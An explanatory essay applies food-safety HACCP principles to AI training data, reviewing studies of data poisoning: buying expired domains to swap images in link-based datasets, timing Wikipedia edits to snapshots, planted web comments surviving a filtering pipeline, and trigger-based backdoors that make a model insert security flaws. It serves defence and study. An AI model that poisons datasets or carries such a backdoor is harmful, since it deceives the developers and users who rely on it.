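# Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points for AI Training Data

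## How food plants control hazards, and how training data is made

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is a method for controlling food-safety hazards during production. A producer lists whatever could make a food unsafe, finds the production steps that can stop each hazard, sets a measurable limit at those steps, and keeps records by lot. A lot is a quantity of material made or collected under the same conditions and tracked under one identifier. Tests of the finished food play a supporting role because they proved to be a poor way to tell whether a food is safe.

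Developers of large language models have a similar problem. A language model learns to produce text from examples, called its training data, much of which is copied from the web. The largest public datasets hold roughly ten trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 76,000 years to read that much, so nobody can check it all by reading it. An outsider may have put some of the text there to change how the finished model behaves. Testing the finished model is weak protection, because a planted behaviour can stay hidden until a particular phrase appears in the input.

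Could the food method, with its tracing by lot, organise the defences of training data? Where does the comparison fail for text from the open web? No developer or standards body appears to have published a HACCP plan for training data. In food production, HACCP is settled practice with a written standard. The mapping from food steps to data steps is a proposal, and its value depends on how well it fits cases that researchers have measured.

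### From astronaut food to an international standard

Around 1960 the American food company Pillsbury began working with NASA and the US Army laboratories at Natick, Massachusetts, on food for astronauts. NASA set strict limits on bacteria in the food. *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) recounts that manufacturers had to test so much product to show it was safe that little was left to use.

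A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one pack in 10,000 carries a dangerous bacterium. Opening 300 packs at random gives about a 3% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires opening roughly 30,000 packs, none of which can then be given to astronauts.

According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the solution drew on a military engineering technique, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which engineers look for every point where a system could fail. Paul Lachance of NASA and Howard Bauman, Pillsbury's lead microbiologist, applied the idea to food and settled on three principles: analyse the hazards, identify the points in the process where someone can control them, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. NASA also made its suppliers keep extensive records, which, according to News21's *Space*, included the origin of raw materials and the names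 of the workers.

Pillsbury presented HACCP publicly in 1971. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup. The canners themselves petitioned for regulation, and rules for low-acid canned food followed in 1973. American law then changed little for twenty years. In 1993 an outbreak of the bacterium *E. coli* O157 killed four children, and within a decade HACCP was compulsory in the US for meat, poultry, seafood and juice. The three principles had meanwhile become seven, and in 1997 a US advisory committee and the international food-standards body aligned their versions.

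It is hard to say how much illness the method has prevented. Jenny Scott of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told NASA that public-health agencies got better at detecting outbreaks over the same years that industry got better at preventing them. Between the early to mid-1990s and the early 2000s, the number of known *Salmonella* outbreaks generally rose, while confirmed cases in them fell.

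### The seven principles in a milk plant

The current reference text is Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022). Codex is the joint food-standards programme of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. The text's seven principles are easiest to follow through the example of a dairy that pasteurises milk by holding it at 72°C for 15 seconds.

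Principle 1 is the hazard analysis. The dairy's team draws a flow diagram of every production step, walks the plant to check the diagram, and lists the hazards at each step. Each entry must be specific, such as "metal from broken blades after chopping" rather than "foreign objects". The team then identifies the significant hazards, which are those reasonably likely to reach an unacceptable level if nobody controls them. For raw milk, the obvious ones are disease-causing bacteria. In a draft of the Codex hygiene code for milk, FAO identifies *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever, as the most heat-resistant of those that don't form spores.

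Principle 2 is to determine the critical control points (CCPs), the steps where control is essential. Here that step is the heating. The 2023 revision of the FDA's Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, a model code for US dairies, requires plants in the voluntary HACCP programme to manage pasteurisation as a CCP. Pasteurisation is also a kill step, which means it destroys the hazard and leaves the product usable.

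Principle 3 is to set a validated critical limit for each CCP. A critical limit is the measurable value that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and validation is the evidence, gathered beforehand, that a control can do what the plan needs. The dairy's limit is 72°C for 15 seconds, and it applies to every particle of the milk, as stated in the State of Indiana's legal definition of pasteurisation. An average isn't enough, because a cold streak down the middle of the pipe could carry live bacteria into the carton. The evidence comes from experiments on whole milk, which also support a slower version, 63°C for 30 minutes. The FAO draft warns against extrapolating those results to higher temperatures. At 80°C the extrapolated holding time would be about 0.22 seconds, which is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to check by experiment.

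Principle 4 is monitoring. *Modified Decision Tree for HACCP*, a filled-in dairy template, requires a thermometer at the exit of the holding tube to read at least 161°F (72°C). The operator checks and signs the temperature chart every two hours and after each run. Where a computer prints the temperature at intervals, the FDA requires a reading at least every five seconds. Codex prefers physical measurements for monitoring because they are quick. Operators don't count bacteria at this stage because the laboratory results could arrive after the milk has left the plant.

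Under Principle 5, the plant writes down in advance the corrective actions it will take when a reading falls below the limit. A properly working pasteuriser has a valve that sends under-heated milk back to the tank at the start of the line. The operator isolates any milk the fault may have affected, quality staff decide whether to reprocess or destroy it, and someone records what happened. Codex also calls for a search for the root cause, which can increase or reduce the amount of product under suspicion.

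Principle 6 covers validation of the whole plan and then verification, the continuing checks that people are following the plan and that it works. Someone other than the person who does the monitoring should do these checks. In the dairy, a supervisor reviews the charts and compares two thermometers. Dairies also test for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme in raw milk that responds to rising temperature much as heat-resistant pathogens do. The University of Guelph's *Dairy Processing* explains that dairies routinely use this test because counting pathogens directly is slow and expensive. If the enzyme is still active, either the heating was inadequate or raw milk has leaked into the finished product.

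Principle 7 is documentation, which covers the charts, calibration records, log of corrective actions, and scientific support for the limits. A plant can also use these records to match a bad hour on the chart to particular cartons if each carton carries a lot number, as food-labelling rules generally require.

Before a plant can apply HACCP, it needs general conditions such as cleaning, staff hygiene, training and traceability, which Codex calls prerequisite programmes. Unlike CCPs, most of these don't target a specific hazard. Washing the floor, for example, makes many hazards less likely but eliminates none. Stier and Sperber attribute most of the food-safety failures that still occur under HACCP to lapses in sanitary design and cleaning, and few to defects in HACCP itself.

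### Log reduction and the juice rule

Food scientists measure a kill step by its log reduction. One log is a tenfold cut in the number of organisms, two logs is a hundredfold cut, and five logs is a 100,000-fold cut. If N₀ organisms go in and N survive, the log reduction is log₁₀(N₀/N).

Two measured quantities connect this to time and temperature. The D value is the time needed to kill 90% of a population at a given temperature. The z value is the rise in temperature that makes D ten times shorter. In a worked problem from University of Guelph food scientists, a dairy heats raw milk containing 400,000 bacteria per millilitre to 79°C for 21 seconds. D is 7 minutes at 65°C, and z is 7°C. The 14-degree difference is two z values, so D falls a hundredfold, to 4.2 seconds. Heating for 21 seconds therefore lasts five D values, and the count falls tenfold five times (a five-log reduction), to 4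 bacteria per millilitre. At 65°C the same reduction would take 35 minutes.

At four bacteria per millilitre, a litre of that milk still holds 4,000, though in a mixed population most of them would be harmless. A log reduction is a ratio, so the number of survivors depends on how many organisms were in the milk to begin with. That is one reason why hygiene on the farm matters even when the pasteuriser works perfectly.

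According to the FAO draft, milk pasteurisation is meant to achieve at least a five-log reduction of *Coxiella burnetii* in whole milk. Thermisation, a milder heat treatment, achieves a general reduction of three to four logs, according to FAO's *Milk and Milk Products* (2011), and leaves the survivors weakened and easier to kill in later steps.

The FDA's 2001 juice rule requires processors to achieve at least a five-log reduction in the most resistant microorganism of public-health significance likely to occur in the juice. Processors can use any treatment, such as heat, ultraviolet light or high pressure, as long as there is evidence that it achieves this reduction. The rule works because microbiologists can identify the microorganism, add a known number to a test batch and count the survivors.

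### Finding the critical control points

Only some of the steps that help control a hazard are critical control points (CCPs). If a plant labelled all of them critical, staff would spread their attention over dozens of readings, few of which mattered. Codex Alimentarius added a new decision tree for identifying CCPs in the 2022 revision of its standard. The team answers four questions for each significant hazard at each step.

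| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? | Not a CCP | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Do specific control measures for the hazard exist at this step? | Go to question 3 | Not a CCP; examine later steps |
| 3. Will a later step prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? | The later step should be the CCP | Go to question 4 |
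| 4. Can this step specifically prevent or eliminate the hazard, or reduce it to an acceptable level? | This step is a CCP | Change the step, the process or the product |

Whether a step is a CCP depends on the hazard. When raw milk arrives at a dairy, one hazard is bacteria. Clean farms cannot guarantee milk free of pathogens, so the answer to question 1 is no. The dairy can test loads and refuse bad ones, so the answer to question 2 is yes. But the pasteuriser will deal with the bacteria later, so under question 3 the pasteuriser is the CCP and reception is not. Another hazard is antibiotic residues from treated cows. Pasteurisation does not reliably destroy them and no later step will, so for that hazard the test at reception is the CCP.

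Two other Codex provisions matter for the comparison with data. If two steps control a hazard only in combination, both count as CCPs. If no step can control a significant hazard, the producer should modify the product or the process.

### How text reaches a language model

Food engineers start from a flow diagram, and a training dataset has one too, although the details differ between developers. The sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication in the middle is called the curation pipeline.

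Training data from the web starts with page owners, such as newspapers, shops, universities and bloggers, who can rewrite or delete their pages at any time. They supply the developer as a farm supplies a dairy, but most have no contract with the developer and don't know that their pages have been collected. On many sites, visitors also write some of the content by leaving comments or editing entries.

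A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, then copies the page. Some developers run their own crawlers, but many start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new collection about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Each saved page includes its web address and the time it was copied. A single dated crawl is arguably the closest equivalent to a food plant's lot. The likeness is loose because, although the same system collected all the pages at around the same time, people wrote them under unrelated conditions.

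Text extraction comes next. A web page arrives as code, with menus, adverts and cookie notices around the article, and an extraction program tries to keep the main text and drop the rest. Programs differ in what they keep, so the same saved page can yield different training text in two datasets.

Developers then filter the text by language and quality. A language filter is usually a small statistical model that estimates how likely a page is to be in English, for example, and discards pages below a chosen score. Some quality filters are simple rules. For its 2021 model Gopher, DeepMind removed pages with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, and pages whose words averaged under three or over ten characters. Later pipelines widely copied these rules. Other quality filters are classifiers trained to favour text resembling a reference set, such as encyclopedia articles or textbooks.

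These cut-offs look a lot like critical limits, because they are numbers that a computer applies to every page to pass or fail it. But developers chose most of them because the resulting models did better on benchmarks, which is evidence about usefulness. In HACCP terms, the cut-offs have not been validated against the hazard, and a fluent, well-spelled page of lies can pass every one.

Deduplication removes repeated text. To find exact copies, a program compares fingerprints of the texts. To find near-copies, it splits each page into short overlapping runs of words, compares a compact sample of those runs, and treats pages as duplicates if they share most of the runs. This removes boilerplate and mirrored sites, but not unwanted text that occurs only once.

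In the mixing stage, the developer combines the filtered web text with other sources, such as computer code, scientific papers and books, and decides how much of each to use in training. The developer may repeat a small but valued source several times, which gives each document in it correspondingly more influence than an ordinary web page. The pipeline then shuffles everything, much as a dairy pools milk from many farms in one silo. In both cases, nobody can trace the contents back to their sources afterwards unless the records from before the mixing survive.

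Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve the prediction. Each document slightly changes many of these numbers, so it can't be withdrawn from the trained model the way a carton of food can be taken off a shelf.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains the model further on example conversations, people's judgments of which answer is better, and tasks that a program can score. There is far less of this data than pretraining text, and it comes from different suppliers, including paid contractors, users of earlier products and other AI models. A person could plausibly read a fair share of it, which would be impossible with the pretraining text.

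### Poisoning, contamination, backdoors and hashes

In training data, a hazard is anything that could make a model behave harmfully or lead people to misjudge it. Hazards get into the data through poisoning or contamination. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a model behaves. Contamination is unwanted material that nobody put there to attack the model, such as illegal images or questions from a test that developers later use to grade it. The food standard Codex Alimentarius makes much the same distinction. It defines a contaminant as something "not intentionally added to food", which leaves deliberate adulteration as a separate problem.

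Someone who intends to poison a dataset can read the published description of its filters and write pages to get past them, whereas *Coxiella* bacteria do not become hardier when a dairy publishes its holding time. A filter's success in removing last year's bad pages is therefore weaker evidence about how it will handle next year's, a problem that does not arise in the heating experiments on milk.

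A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound computer code except when a request contains some odd phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. A tester who does not know the phrase sees only sound code. This is a harder problem than the astronauts' food, where one pack in 10,000 was bad and enough random sampling would eventually find it. The chance that an ordinary test question contains the trigger may be practically nil, so thousands more ordinary questions add almost nothing. Guessing the trigger doesn't help much either, because there are nearly 12 million strings of just five lowercase letters, and a trigger can be longer and need not be a word.

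Lot tracing requires developers to know whether a file has changed. They check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. SHA-256, a common kind, produces a 64-character fingerprint for a file of any size, and changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different fingerprint. Someone who recorded a dataset's hash in March can recompute it in June to see whether the contents have changed. Dairy inspectors similarly fix seals to a pasteuriser's controls after testing, as the FDA requires, so that nobody can alter a setting undetected. Neither hashes nor seals certify quality, and if a file was already poisoned when its hash was recorded, the hash will still match as long as the file stays the same.

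Hashes contribute to provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. A full record for a web page would include its address, the time of the crawl, the version of each filter and the mixture the page ended up in.

### What a hazard plan needs

The milk plan works because the dairy knows the hazard down to the species of bacterium, has a step that removes it and leaves the milk drinkable, and has a measurable limit at that step, based on experiments. An operator can therefore use a thermometer to tell safe milk from unsafe milk, without looking for bacteria.

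All three are in doubt for training data. A developer may know that strangers can plant text without knowing what the planted text looks like. The usual pipeline steps sort pages by language, quality and novelty, and only experiments can show whether any of them also removes poison. A data counterpart to the limit of 72°C for 15 seconds would have to be a number, perhaps a count of bad documents or a share of the dataset, below which a model is reliably unharmed.

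## Image links and Wikipedia snapshots that change before download

A web page can change between the day someone chooses it for a dataset and the day someone else downloads it, and this is the hazard that best fits the comparison with a milk plant. A developer can guard against it without knowing what planted material looks like, because any change can count as a failure. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured the problem for image datasets and for Wikipedia, and proposed controls for both. A security conference published a revised version in 2024, and by then some maintainers had changed what they release.

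### Old links with new owners

Models that recognise or generate images learn from images paired with captions, which usually come from the page where the image appeared. Maintainers of the largest collections rarely publish the images themselves, because the files are large (several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B) and copyright and privacy rules limit copying. They instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the live web, sometimes years later.

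CommonPool, released in 2023, is a list of links to 12.8 billion images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants the dataset must scrape the web again to get it. In *How to deal with images that cannot be downloaded?* (2023), a user called vtddggg asked the maintainers to release the image files. Gabriel Ilharco, one of the maintainers, declined, explaining that with links, an image deleted at its source also disappears from the dataset, whereas public copies would remain.

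Distributing links instead of images lets people withdraw a photo, but it also lets someone else replace it. Domain names are rented for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. The dataset still lists the old address and caption, but the new owner chooses which image people download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address.

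They studied ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned images. In 2022 they looked up every domain in the datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. According to the paper's text, 0.02% to 0.79% of the images were obtainable for $1,000, depending on the dataset. The table in the 2024 version gives lower minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%, probably because the authors recalculated them with 2023 prices.

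| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Obtainable for $1,000 (at least) | Image hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | After the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | After the study |
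| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | After the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | Approximate only |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | After the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | After the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | After the study |

Older lists of image links generally contain more expired domains, but new lists have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, someone could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

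Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

To test whether so few images matter, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. For each of ten target labels, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. All the replaced images came from domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total. The model then gave the chosen picture the wrong label in six of the ten cases. In a second test, which also replaced 1,000 images per target, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsuitable. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with only ten targets per test. Still, $60 would have bought control of about forty times as many images as the researchers replaced for each target,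 though not necessarily images with suitable captions.

An old list of image links is dangerous only if people still download from it. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error instead of an image to every request, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they found one domain with both a new owner and different images, which belonged to a speculator serving adverts. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M either.

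### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers regular copies of the whole encyclopedia, called snapshots or dumps. Many training sets have included them. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset.

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. At the time of the study, a program copied the English articles twice a month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace, over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could therefore estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. In what they call frontrunning, someone makes a bad edit just before that moment, so it goes into the snapshot and stays there after editors repair the live page.

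The researchers made no edits themselves. They used 18 months of public editing records to calculate that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They then estimated that if someone made one well-timed bad edit to every English article, 6.5% of those edits would reach the snapshot. The estimate is cautious about timing because it counts an edit as too late if the snapshot program might already have copied the article, and it allows editors the longest plausible time to undo it. But it leaves out Wikipedia's blocks and limits on rapid editing, which would stop anyone from attempting this on such a scale.

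Smaller Wikipedias tend to be easier targets. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The programs finish small encyclopedias faster and at a more regular pace, so their timing is easier to predict. Training sets for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

### The defences as hazard-plan entries

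Carlini and colleagues propose defending against split-view poisoning by having maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which users check on download. They propose defending against frontrunning by either copying the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors review recent changes. The table below translates these defences, which they do not describe in food terms, into HACCP form. The 24-hour figures come from their examples, but most of the monitoring and corrective actions are added here.

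| Control | Critical limit | Monitoring | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check when an image arrives | The image's SHA-256 hash matches the listed hash exactly | The download program computes the hash of every file | Discard the image and its caption, log the address, and check whether a domain with many failures has a new owner |
| Delay before releasing a snapshot | At least 24 hours pass between copying an article and releasing it | The snapshot program logs both times and collects the reversals that trusted editors make in between | Apply those reversals; keep the snapshot back if the wait was too short |
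| Random copying order | The order is unpredictable and the copying takes at least 24 hours | The program logs when it copied each article | Scrap the snapshot and copy again in a new order |

Under Codex's decision tree, the image download is a critical control point. General precautions, such as choosing reputable websites, can't control the hazard, because a reputable site can lapse too. The hash check is specific to this hazard and can eliminate it, and no later step in the usual pipeline compares the image with the original.

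Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, controls the critical step of making the snapshot. A developer who distrusts a snapshot could still check it afterwards by comparing it with Wikipedia's public record of edits that were later reversed.

Hash checks are much stronger than the Wikipedia controls. No published method can produce a different image with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the listed hash is right and the check runs, it will catch a substituted image. The Wikipedia controls only reduce the hazard, and by far less than the five-log reduction that milk pasteurisation aims for. According to Carlini and colleagues, extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversals that arrive in time from 50% to 90%. This would cut the bad edits left in the snapshot to a fifth of their current number, a 0.7-log reduction. Random copying over 24 hours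 would protect 89.5% of articles, a reduction of just under one log.

Even those figures may overstate how well the delay works, because they cover only edits that somebody eventually reversed and omit those that nobody noticed. An attacker could also choose a rarely visited article or a language with few editors, or make changes that look fine to a human reader. The estimate for random order also assumes that nobody uses spare accounts to restore a bad edit after its removal.

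Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it before publication. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't report that Wikimedia had adopted either defence.

### The sound images that a hash check rejects

A yes-or-no limit is easy to monitor, but it flags harmless changes as well as attacks. If a website compresses its images to load faster, every image's hash changes, even though a visitor would see no difference.

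Carlini and colleagues used Conceptual Captions 3M, for which they had the original files from 2018, to measure how often images change. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict hash check would have rejected 62% of the images that were still online. Since the search for hijacked domains had turned up only the advertiser, nearly all the rejected images were presumably harmless, which is a good reason to look for a different control.

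One alternative is a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to stay the same when an image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M came with these hashes. They would reject far fewer good images, but an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to them wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack. Perceptual hashes may still help separate ordinary changes from suspicious ones, if someone also checks whether the domain has a new owner.

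The effect of losing these images is less clear. Carlini and colleagues believe that losing two-thirds of a dataset makes it much less useful. Ilharco, in the GitHub discussion, said that changing the size of a dataset often has little effect on the trained model as long as the remaining images are of the same kind. In his team's experiments, training on half of the unfiltered image pool worked almost as well as training on all of it. But his comment was about failed downloads of a few per cent, and the experiments used much larger pools. The images that survive a hash check may also differ in kind, because they come from sites that don't change their files. Settling the question would require training models on the same dataset before and after a strict check.

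The other limitation is that a match, as with any hash, is no evidence that the image was good to begin with, and it may not even be the image originally listed. LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to the poisoning study (LAION, 2024). The dataset had come out in 2022, so if an image changed before the hashing, its hash records the changed version. LAION later used the same hashes to find links to known illegal images that its original filters had missed. A check at download would have accepted those images because they matched their hashes.

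### Who checks the hashes now

Six of the ten datasets adopted the proposed hashes: the two Conceptual Captions sets and the four from LAION. LAION-400M's maintainers made them optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three large datasets released after the study's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no image hashes, but Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released a SHA-256 hash for every image in *DataComp*'s CommonPool and cited the poisoning study as the reason.

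A published hash is useful only if someone compares it with the downloaded file. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined six popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes, and the PubFig one required users to run a separate script. In HACCP terms, the hashes set a critical limit, but most of the programs did not monitor it.

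For the larger datasets, most of the monitoring depends on one free program, img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests the researchers logged. They added a hash check to it, but the check is still off by default in version 1.47.0, according to the program's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *img2dataset*. The program computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each file, but compares it with the listed hash only if the user asks. The page recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will drop some good images that websites have slightly changed. The download command that a user copied from DataComp's script in July 2023 didn't switch on the check either.

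There doesn't appear to be a published count of users who turn the check on, so the six adoptions show that the control is available but give little indication of how many models it has protected.

Reviewers for the 2024 conference raised the related objection that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it doesn't expose a fundamental flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked that protection, and that attacks on well-understood software flaws are still worrying because people often fail to apply the known fix. Their reply is the more useful argument for a hazard plan. Most of the food-safety failures under HACCP that Stier and Sperber describe also happened because people neglected known precautions.

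Links in the old lists keep going dead. In the spring of 2023, soon after DataComp's release, users and maintainers in the GitHub discussion typically downloaded 90% to 95% of the images they tried, and one user expected the rate to keep falling. That August, another user got only about 86%, but reached 92% after giving the machine a public internet address, so not every failed download means a dead link. A dead link is harmless in itself, but some links die because a domain has expired, and a new owner of the domain can make them work again.

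Two people who download the same list at different times therefore get different datasets. One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could know that their 92% was the same as somebody else's. Romain Beaumont, who wrote img2dataset, answered that it would make more sense to accept that the web changes and adapt training methods to it. That may work for ordinary decay, which removes images more or less regardless of what they show, but it works poorly against poisoning, because an attacker chooses which images to replace.

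A food producer would treat each download as a separate lot, with its own date and list of what arrived. The hashes that img2dataset stores by default would be a good start on such a record, even when nobody uses them to reject anything. Many organisations don't seem to keep such a record. According to *Datasig* (2025), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, most organisations can't say exactly what data they used to train a model.

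*Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding part of Incidents1M, a dataset of labelled disaster photos that exists only as links. The download program accepted a file only after confirming that it was complete, and replaced each failed link with another from the list. This kept incomplete files out and the dataset at its planned size. But a complete file can still be a different photo from the one originally linked, which can be detected only by comparing it with a record of the original.

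*Public Domain 12M* (2024) takes a more thorough approach and stores the images itself, so users download fixed copies that no stranger can change through an old domain. In Codex's terms, this changes the process so that the hazard no longer arises. Storing the images is possible because they are believed to be in the public domain. Most images on the web are under copyright, and for those, a list of links with hashes may be the best a maintainer can lawfully offer.

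Hash checks require an original file to compare against, and snapshot delays require editors who will notice a bad change. When an ordinary web crawl such as Common Crawl saves a page for the first time, it has no earlier version known to be good, and usually nobody is reviewing the page. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a caption and image only if they appear together on many different websites, which would force an attacker to plant the same material many times. They left the details to future work.

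## Public comments followed through a text-filtering pipeline

Many web pages have a comment box, and whatever visitors write in it becomes part of the page a crawler saves. HALFLIFE, a July 2026 analysis by Graf and colleagues, estimates how much of this text would end up in a training dataset.

The method resembles the experiments behind the juice rule, with planted comments instead of bacteria. The researchers simulated inserting comments into 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and ran the altered pages through a real curation pipeline. They posted nothing on other people's websites, because this could have harmed users. To confirm that a posted comment would reach a crawler, they installed their own copy of WordPress, the publishing software used by 85% of the pages with comments. They kept the default settings and posted test comments without creating an account. The comments appeared in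 the saved page and in the text that an extraction program took from it.

The pipeline came from Dolma 3, the dataset the Allen Institute for AI built for its open Olmo 3 language models. The institute publishes its filters, so outsiders can run them.

### One comment in 25

HALFLIFE multiplies the chances of getting through each step, where each chance applies only to text that got through the step before:

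P(included) = P(injectable) × P(extracted) × P(passes the filters)

P(injectable) is the chance that a page in the crawl lets an outsider add a comment. The researchers estimated it at 3.4%. In a wider count, covering 100 of the 100,000 files in Common Crawl's December 2025 collection, they found 372,883 pages with a comment system, 84,429 of which let visitors post without an account. Vaughan and Nagel (2025) report in *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the whole collection has 2.16 billion pages, so 100 files should hold about 2.2 million. Anyone would then be able to comment on roughly 3.9% of pages, which is close to the 3.4% in the formula.

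Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Three rounds of filtering then kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them, or 5.5% combined. The first two rates cover the rule-based checks and the test for English, and the third covers the later steps, in which Dolma 3 removes duplicates and low-scoring pages. Multiplying all the study's factors gives about 0.13%, slightly less than the 0.15% stated in its introduction.

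HALFLIFE reports percentages. The table's third column, which is not in the study, converts them to log reductions using the food scientists' formula.

| Step | Share that gets through | Log reduction | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can comment on the page | 3.4% | 1.47 | Website owner |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 0.14 | Developer |
| First filter stage | 28.8% | 0.54 | Developer |
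| Second filter stage | 40.4% | 0.39 | Developer |
| Third filter stage | 47.1% | 0.33 | Developer |
| All steps | 0.13% | 2.87 | |

The total reduction is 2.9 logs, close to the three to four that thermisation achieves in milk, but half of it comes from pages where nobody could have posted a comment. The filtering shouldn't get credit for that half, because someone who wants to plant text will choose pages that accept it. After that, only the developer's steps can remove the text. Those steps achieve about 1.4 logs, which lets through roughly one comment in 25 and is well short of the five logs that pasteurisation aims for.

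The 3.4% may also be too high. The researchers looked for comment forms in each page's saved code, and they couldn't tell from that code whether the website's server blocks automated posts.

The filter rates are for one pipeline and could be quite different for another. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three text-extraction programs (extractors) and applied identical filters to the results. Only 39% of the pages that passed the filters did so with more than one extractor. The three sets of pages produced models with similar scores on standard language tests, so a developer could switch extractors without noticing any difference in the model, even though the switch might change the survival rate of planted text. HALFLIFE also uses Common Crawl as a stand-in for the private crawlers of large AI companies, which may visit different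 pages and filter them differently.

### Pouring away the milk

The Dolma 3 filters remove 94.5% of the planted comments that reach them, but they also remove 92.8% of ordinary comments. Pasteurisation, by contrast, removes the bacteria and leaves the milk. A dairy that poured away 945 of every 1,000 litres at random would also achieve a 1.3-log reduction in total bacteria, but the remaining 55 litres would be as dangerous to drink as before.

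A fairer measure of the filters compares their effect on planted comments with their effect on ordinary ones. Dividing 5.5% by 7.2% gives 0.76, so filtering makes planted text about a quarter rarer relative to ordinary comments, a log reduction of 0.12.

According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the pipeline, the rule-based and English-language filters cut 252.6 billion crawled pages to 38.8 billion, a pass rate of 15.4%. The corresponding rate for HALFLIFE's pages with planted comments is 11.6%, again about three-quarters of the overall rate. The comparison is rough because the *Olmo 3* figures cover 104 crawls, while HALFLIFE used a small sample.

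The filters reduce the number of planted comments, but because they are unselective, a developer can undo that reduction by collecting more pages. Developers usually want a certain amount of text, so if a filter discards most of a crawl, they can add more crawls, which bring in more planted comments. The lack of selectivity might not matter if harm depended on the number of planted documents and the developer used only what was left of one crawl. Since about 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor in experiments, the reduction isn't much protection.

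Some of the apparent reduction also comes from filtering by language rather than quality. In the sample of raw Common Crawl pages that *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined, 28.1% were in English. A filter that only kept English pages would therefore reduce comments scattered evenly over the web by 0.55 logs, but would not reduce comments on English pages at all. The same study ran three known kinds of poisoned text through several public pipelines, and their survival rates differed from those of the clean originals by at most 6.4 percentage points, so the weakness isn't unique to Dolma 3.

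This is probably because the filters evaluate whole pages. A comment is usually a small part of a page, and the article above it largely determines whether the page passes. One of HALFLIFE's test comments claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The page containing it scored about 0.003 for quality, about 300 times the required threshold.

The researchers also tested whether persistence would help an attacker. They had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but survival did not rise significantly. This may offer little reassurance, because if the article mostly determines whether a page passes the filter, a badly written comment would get through about as often as a polished one.

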